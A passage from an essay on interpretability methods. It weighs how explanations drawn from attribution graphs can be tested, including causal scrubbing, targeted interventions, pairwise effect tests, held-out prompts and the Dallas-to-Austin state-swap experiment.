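Causal scrubbing would take more work on an attribution graph than any other test described here. The researcher would have to define what each supernode represents precisely enough to sort prompts by it, then supply many prompts for each value. Redwood's test of its full hypothesis about parentheses used up to 51 different inputs in a single run. A Houston prompt may also activate different "Texas" features from the Dallas prompt, in which case the researcher would have to identify those features and swap them in as a group.

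### A graph as a hypothesis for targeted experiments

Defenders of attribution graphs can reply that these standards are meant for finished explanations, whereas a graph is a hypothesis about one prompt. Researchers test that hypothesis with targeted experiments, such as suppressing a supernode and checking what changes downstream. On this view, whether the graph's predictions are correct matters more than whether the pruned graph passes a keep-only test.

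Testing specific claims partly solves the problem, since a hypothesis doesn't have to be the only one that fits. But the researcher chooses which claims to test, and with frozen attention some of them are almost certain to hold. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, because a null result may reflect the redundancy that Chen, He and Mesgarani describe rather than a mistake in the graph.

The pairwise test in *DifFRACT* compares predicted and measured effects for every pair of a graph's top 30 features, so no one has to choose by hand which claims to test. But it uses the graph before pruning and compares the sizes of the effects, not their signs, so it doesn't test the explanation a person builds from the displayed subgraph.

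Held-out prompts can test the explanation that a graph suggests, because researchers can use it to predict the model's behavior on them before running them. This takes only some writing and a few runs of the model. The prompts must be ones for which rival explanations predict different results. In the pronoun task, prompts with two names of different genders could never have exposed the wrong rule, but a handful with names of the same gender did so immediately.

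An intervention helps identify the mechanism only if rival mechanisms predict different results. In the two-step account of the Dallas prompt, the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas". A rival account is that it recalls "Austin" directly from "Dallas". Prompts about Houston can't distinguish these accounts, because the model could also have memorised "Austin" as the answer for Houston. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones can distinguish them, because direct recall would still produce "Austin". When Hanna and colleagues made this swap, the answer changed, which shows that a route through the state exists. At the intervention strengths they used, however, the result can't show how much of the original answer came through that route.
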